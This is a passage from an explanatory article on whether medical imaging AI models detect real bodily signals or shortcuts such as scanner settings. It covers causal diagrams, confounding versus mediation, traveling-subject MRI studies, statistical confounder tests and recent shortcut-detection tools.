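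| Sex, retina | 85% accuracy in eyes without foveal disease | Vessels, ring around the disc | At most about 4% for the best network | Hand measurements, depth scans | Real bodily difference, mostly unexplained |
| Heart disease, retina | Tested in about a fifth of studies | Age and sex | They reach AUC 0.67, the photograph 0.70 | Later heart attacks | Real, but adds little |
| Knee pain, X-ray | Nearly as good at left-out centres | Partly: 19 known features | 73% of the score's variation | Later severe pain | Some signal from the knee likely, racial gap unsettled |
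| Sex, iris | — | Eye make-up | Possibly all of the 80% accuracy | Women without make-up | Little sign of a difference in texture |
| Sexual orientation, face | AUC 0.66–0.77 in two replications | Grooming, camera angle, brightness | Survey answers do as well for women | Face measurements, which conflict | Real association, link to face shape unproven |
| MSI, bowel cancer slide | AUC 0.84 in Germany | Immune cells, disorganised tissue | — | Laboratory test | Useful for choosing whom to test |
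| BRAF, bowel cancer slide | Held up with hospitals kept apart | MSI | Probably a good part | DNA sequencing | Not specific enough to choose a drug |
| Alzheimer's, blood DNA | AUC 0.78 in 25 people | Fragment length | Most of the classifier's output | None for sample handling | Unsettled |
| Best move, chess | — | Shown only by example | — | Game results | Strong play certain, teaching effect uncertain |
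| Research results | Better than chance on unpublished work | Partly: hints in the abstract | — | The experiment | Some real forecasting ability |

A model's success at other institutions does little to show whether it has made a discovery or found a shortcut. Models that predict race from chest X-rays work very well at new hospitals, yet the source of their predictions is among the least certain in the table.

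Explaining a network's performance doesn't make a discovery credible. For the iris, the named cue could account for all of the performance, so the original claim looks weak. The named features of the retina account for almost none of the best network's performance, but other instruments also detect differences between men's and women's eyes, which supports the finding.

DNA sequencing or a later heart attack shows whether a prediction was right, but not how the model made it. For race, an independent check adds nothing because the label is what the patient reports, so the dispute is entirely about which cue the model uses.

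### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Suppose 500 patients belong to a group and 500 do not, and a network has found a faint texture in their X-rays that people cannot see. Here are two possible explanations, with arrows for causes and a dash for a link that does not run through the body:

- attribute → tissue → texture
- attribute — machine setting → texture

In the first, 80% of members and 20% of the others have a kind of tissue that always produces the texture. In the second, technicians use a particular setting for 80% of members and 20% of the others, nobody records it, and the setting always produces the texture. Both explanations lead to the same counts:

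| | Texture | No texture |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 100 |
| Others | 100 | 400 |

The network's accuracy is 80% and its AUC is 0.80 under either explanation. Accuracy, AUC and calibration depend only on the images and labels, so none of them can show which explanation is correct. Data from a million more patients would only make these estimates more precise. A saliency map would highlight the same pixels, and a test at a second hospital where technicians have the same habits would give the same result.

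The problem extends beyond this example. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) point out that for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. The same method for reducing bias can be right under one model and wrong under the other. *Causality matters in medical imaging* notes that researchers can generally work out the causes only if they know how the data came about.

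*No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds selection to such diagrams. If a hospital X-rays one group at routine check-ups and another only in emergencies, signs of illness in its X-rays will predict group membership even if the two groups are equally healthy in the wider population.

### Imaging the same people on different machines

An intervention can separate the two explanations. Take 50 members and 50 others, and X-ray each person once with the setting and once without it:

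| | If the tissue causes the texture | If the setting causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture in both images | 50 people | 0 |
| Texture in neither image | 50 people | 0 |
| Texture only with the setting | 0 | 100 people |

A hundred people are enough to answer a question that a million ordinary records could not. Both causes may contribute, so researchers would measure how much of the AUC remains when everyone has the same setting.

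A second X-ray exposes a patient to extra radiation, so a hospital could instead assign each patient to a machine or setting at random. The setting would then no longer correlate with the attribute. The AUC would stay at 0.80 if the tissue causes the texture and fall to 0.50 if the setting does.

Brain researchers already do the first kind of experiment, since MRI uses no X-rays. For *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (2019), Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, a different team from the one that measured retinas, had nine healthy men travel to 12 sites for a total of 411 scanning sessions. They also had scans of 805 patients and volunteers from nine of the sites. In that larger collection, about a third of the 35,778 measured connections between brain regions differed significantly from site to site. The cause was hard to identify from those scans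 alone, because each site had its own scanners and its own participants. The travellers were the same people at every site, so differences between their scans at different sites had to come mainly from the scanning.

The team combined the two datasets to estimate the effects of the scanners and of who took part separately. Each effect was at least as large as those of the psychiatric disorders that researchers want to detect. But the travellers were all men aged 24 to 32, so the estimates may not apply to women, older people or patients.

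Scans of brain structure have the same problem. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, 14 people each went through four scanners, and measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between scanners.

Researchers could scan the same patients on two machines to test whether AI predicts race from a cue in the patient or in the machine. If the AI still predicted race accurately on both, they would know that the cue comes from the patient, but not whether it reflects ancestry or living conditions.

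### How adjustment can erase a real signal

When researchers can't repeat the scans, they usually adjust for other factors or compare patients who match on them. In the first diagram, suppose they compare only people with the same kind of tissue. All 500 people with the texture-producing tissue have the texture and none of the others do, so within each group the texture no longer predicts anything, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

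In the second diagram, comparing only people with the same machine setting produces the same drop. This drop exposes a shortcut because the setting is a confounder. The tissue, however, is a mediator, so adjusting for it removes the effect that the researchers hoped to discover. As with tumour grade, the statistics cannot show which has happened.

Several of the factors in the earlier cases could be either confounders or mediators. Body build may be one way in which ancestry shows in an X-ray, or it may reflect income and diet. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, criticise adjusting for every recorded factor on the assumption that more adjustment can do no harm. They propose measuring how much bias each set of adjustments leaves. That would help researchers choose which confounders to adjust for, but they would still need medical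 knowledge to recognise a mediator.

Correcting for the hospital carries a similar risk. Suppose one hospital scans mostly people with depression and another mostly people with schizophrenia. If researchers subtract each hospital's average from its scans, they remove much of the difference between the disorders along with the difference between the scanners. The brain-scan team used its travellers to subtract the scanner effects alone, but this reduced those effects by only 29%.

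Removing an attribute from a model's features has the same ambiguity. Jones and Glocker prove that, with unlimited data, removing it cannot improve predictions if new patients resemble the training patients in every respect, including how doctors label them. Removal can help only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used.

They also show how such a bias gets into a model. In 11 combinations of image collection and attribute, they relabeled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When networks could identify the group only with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy on correctly labeled patients did not fall significantly. When the group was easier to identify, as it is in chest X-rays, accuracy in the mislabeled group tended to fall further. A network that can recognise a group can learn that group's labeling errors. If the test labels had contained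 the same errors, the network's mistakes would have been counted as correct.

### Testing for a recorded confounder

A model's predictions can differ between hospitals for an innocent reason. If one hospital has more pneumonia, a perfect pneumonia detector will give its patients higher scores on average. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore asks whether the predictions still depend on the hospital among patients who have the same true label. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

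*ŷ* ⊥ *c* | *y*,

where *ŷ* is the prediction, *c* the confounder and *y* the true label. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

The test, which Spisak calls the partial confounder test, has three steps:

1. Estimate how the confounder depends on the true label.
2. Shuffle the confounder's values between patients many times, in a way that preserves this dependence but breaks any further link with the predictions.
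3. Count how often a shuffled version matches the predictions at least as closely as the real one does. That share is the *p*-value.

The test does not require retraining the model. In simulations with 1,000 people, it nearly always detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 people, a confounder had to explain about 12% to be detected, and the test still missed some of that size. A large *p*-value in a small study is therefore only weak evidence that the predictions are free of confounding.

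Spisak applied the test to a model that detects autism from the brain scans of 866 people at many centres. The original model had an AUC of 0.71, and its predictions clearly depended on the centre. Two standard corrections each raised the AUC to 0.75. Although the AUC was the same, the test found no sign of remaining bias after one correction, while after the other the predictions still depended on the centre (*p* = 0.009).

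The test can also find confounders that few people would suspect. A model that predicted intelligence from brain scans depended on when in the project a person was scanned. Spisak suggests that different kinds of people may have volunteered as the project became better known.

A companion test checks whether the confounder could explain all of a model's success. The model in the two-hospital example would fail both tests. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a recent study of UK Biobank participants, uses both.

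A significant result does not prove that the model has taken a shortcut. If pneumonia is more severe at one hospital, a good model may give that hospital's patients higher scores than patients elsewhere with the same yes-or-no label. The factor may also be a mediator. Eye length is part of the bodily difference between men and women, but with enough people the test would flag it, because retinas that look more masculine tend to belong to slightly longer eyes even within one sex. The test also cannot be applied to a setting that nobody recorded.

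### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Newer software tests different parts of the problem. The table includes Spisak's test for comparison.

| Tool | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spisak's test | Predictions, true labels, a recorded confounder | Predictions that follow the confounder when the label is the same | Unrecorded confounders |
| OSCAR | Attribute labels, three networks, aligned images | A disease model that relies on the same regions as an attribute model | Different cues in the same region |
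| SHORTKIT-ML | A model's features, disease and attribute labels | Attribute information in the features | Whether the model uses it |
| RoentMod | Chest X-rays and a model to test | Predictions that change when an unrelated disease is added | Invisible changes made by the editing |

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which turns saliency maps into a statistical test. OSCAR ranks image regions by their importance to three networks: the disease model under test, a disease model trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts an attribute. If the tested model and the attribute network rank the regions similarly, beyond what the balanced model explains, the tested model probably relies on cues to the attribute.

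To check this, they trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using a dataset in which 99.5% of the patients with fluid were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they made the dataset more balanced. In one type of network, a probe for sex had nearly the same AUC for the most biased version (0.924) as for the balanced one (0.909), which is further evidence that finding sex encoded in a network does not show that the network uses it.

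Achara and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by turning down the suspicious regions. They tested this on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was sex. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% for one network. On chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for a second network it fell slightly. They suggest that the signs of sex are spread across the chest, which leaves no single region to turn down. OSCAR would be even less useful for the retina, where almost any network relies on the disc, the vessels and the macula.

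*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of more than 20 detectors that look for sex, age, race or other attributes in a model's features. The team tested 12 of them on artificial data, and three reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. The team recommends ignoring those three and looking for agreement among the others. On chest X-rays, only two to five of the remaining ten detectors agreed that an attribute was present, compared with seven on photographs of faces.

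The toolkit's linear probes detected sex but not race in the X-ray features. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features represent race in a more complicated way. But linear probes in other studies have predicted race from such features, so the toolkit's cut-off for a positive result may be too high.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an intervention. It uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real, normal X-ray, then checks whether a model's scores for other diseases change. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. Adding one disease raised the scores for others in all four existing models tested. In one model, adding a lung mass raised every other score by 20 to 58 percentiles.

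Some of those increases may be correct. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the edited images whichever disease the team had requested, so a model that predicted one was often right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may include changes that radiologists cannot see, a weakness of counterfactual images. As a control, researchers could run normal X-rays through the generator without requesting a disease. If the scores still rose, the editing itself would be the cause.

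### Are invisible patterns real?

Researchers use these tools on the assumption that an invisible cue is suspect. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers normally use such cues. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They suspected that the changes add real but invisible evidence for the class the network wrongly chooses, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

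To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They built a training set this way, so nearly every image looked mislabeled to a person. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labeling every dog "cat". They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

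| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The result from the fixed rule is the most striking, because a network that had learned what dogs look like from that set would call a normal dog a cat. The networks could do well only by learning invisible patterns that also exist in normal photographs.

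One objection is that the second network only inherits what the first one learned from correctly labeled images, since the first one guided the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only the invisible patterns could have passed that knowledge to the second network.

Later papers dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for real features, which is that they should help a network learn a good general representation of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a particular network and contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases.

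The experiment shows that patterns people cannot see can predict labels in new images, but those images came from the same collections as the training images. If the cat photographs tended to come from different cameras than the dog photographs, a trace of the camera could predict the label as well as a trace of the animal. Either causal diagram could therefore explain the result, just as either could explain a high AUC on new patients from the same hospital.

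### Using a cue before anyone understands it

An artefact is a pattern that an instrument produces consistently when it interacts with the world, so it is neither a feature of the world nor random noise. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, and a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn had changed. Once physicists understood the effect, they could use it to measure speed, as weather radar does now.

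One philosophical response to Ilyas and colleagues is that networks may create artefacts of this kind while processing an image. Discarding them would waste information, and trusting them without knowing their origin could lead to false conclusions. Whether an artefact is an error also depends on what it is used for. For example, when a program approximates a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. This overshoot helps someone timing a heartbeat but misleads someone measuring its voltage.

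Researchers could look for such artefacts by training networks of very different designs on the same images. If only networks of one design detect a pattern, it is more likely to come from that design's processing. But a pattern could still come from the scanner or the hospital even if all the networks detect it, because they all learned from the same images.

Acquisition artefacts can be useful in the same way. If a hospital knows that its technicians raise the exposure for larger patients, it can use the exposure as a sign of body size. It can also predict that this will stop working when new machines set the exposure differently.

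The best argument against relying on a cue that nobody understands is that doctors who do not know why a prediction works do not know which change will break it. A software update could remove the cue without making the images look any different. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. They suggest training models to ignore such patterns, though this can make the models less accurate.

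Today, the case for a drug that nobody fully understands depends on trials that randomly assign patients to treatments. Most of these prediction studies lack that kind of intervention, which weakens the common reply that medicine often works without full explanations. Doctors did prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

Hospitals could run such a trial by randomly choosing which patients' doctors see a model's predictions and then comparing the two groups' health. If the patients whose doctors saw the predictions did better, doctors would have a good reason to use the model at those hospitals for as long as the equipment and the patients stayed similar. The trial would not show whether the cue came from the body or the machine, so anyone claiming a discovery about the body would still need to test the same patients on different machines.
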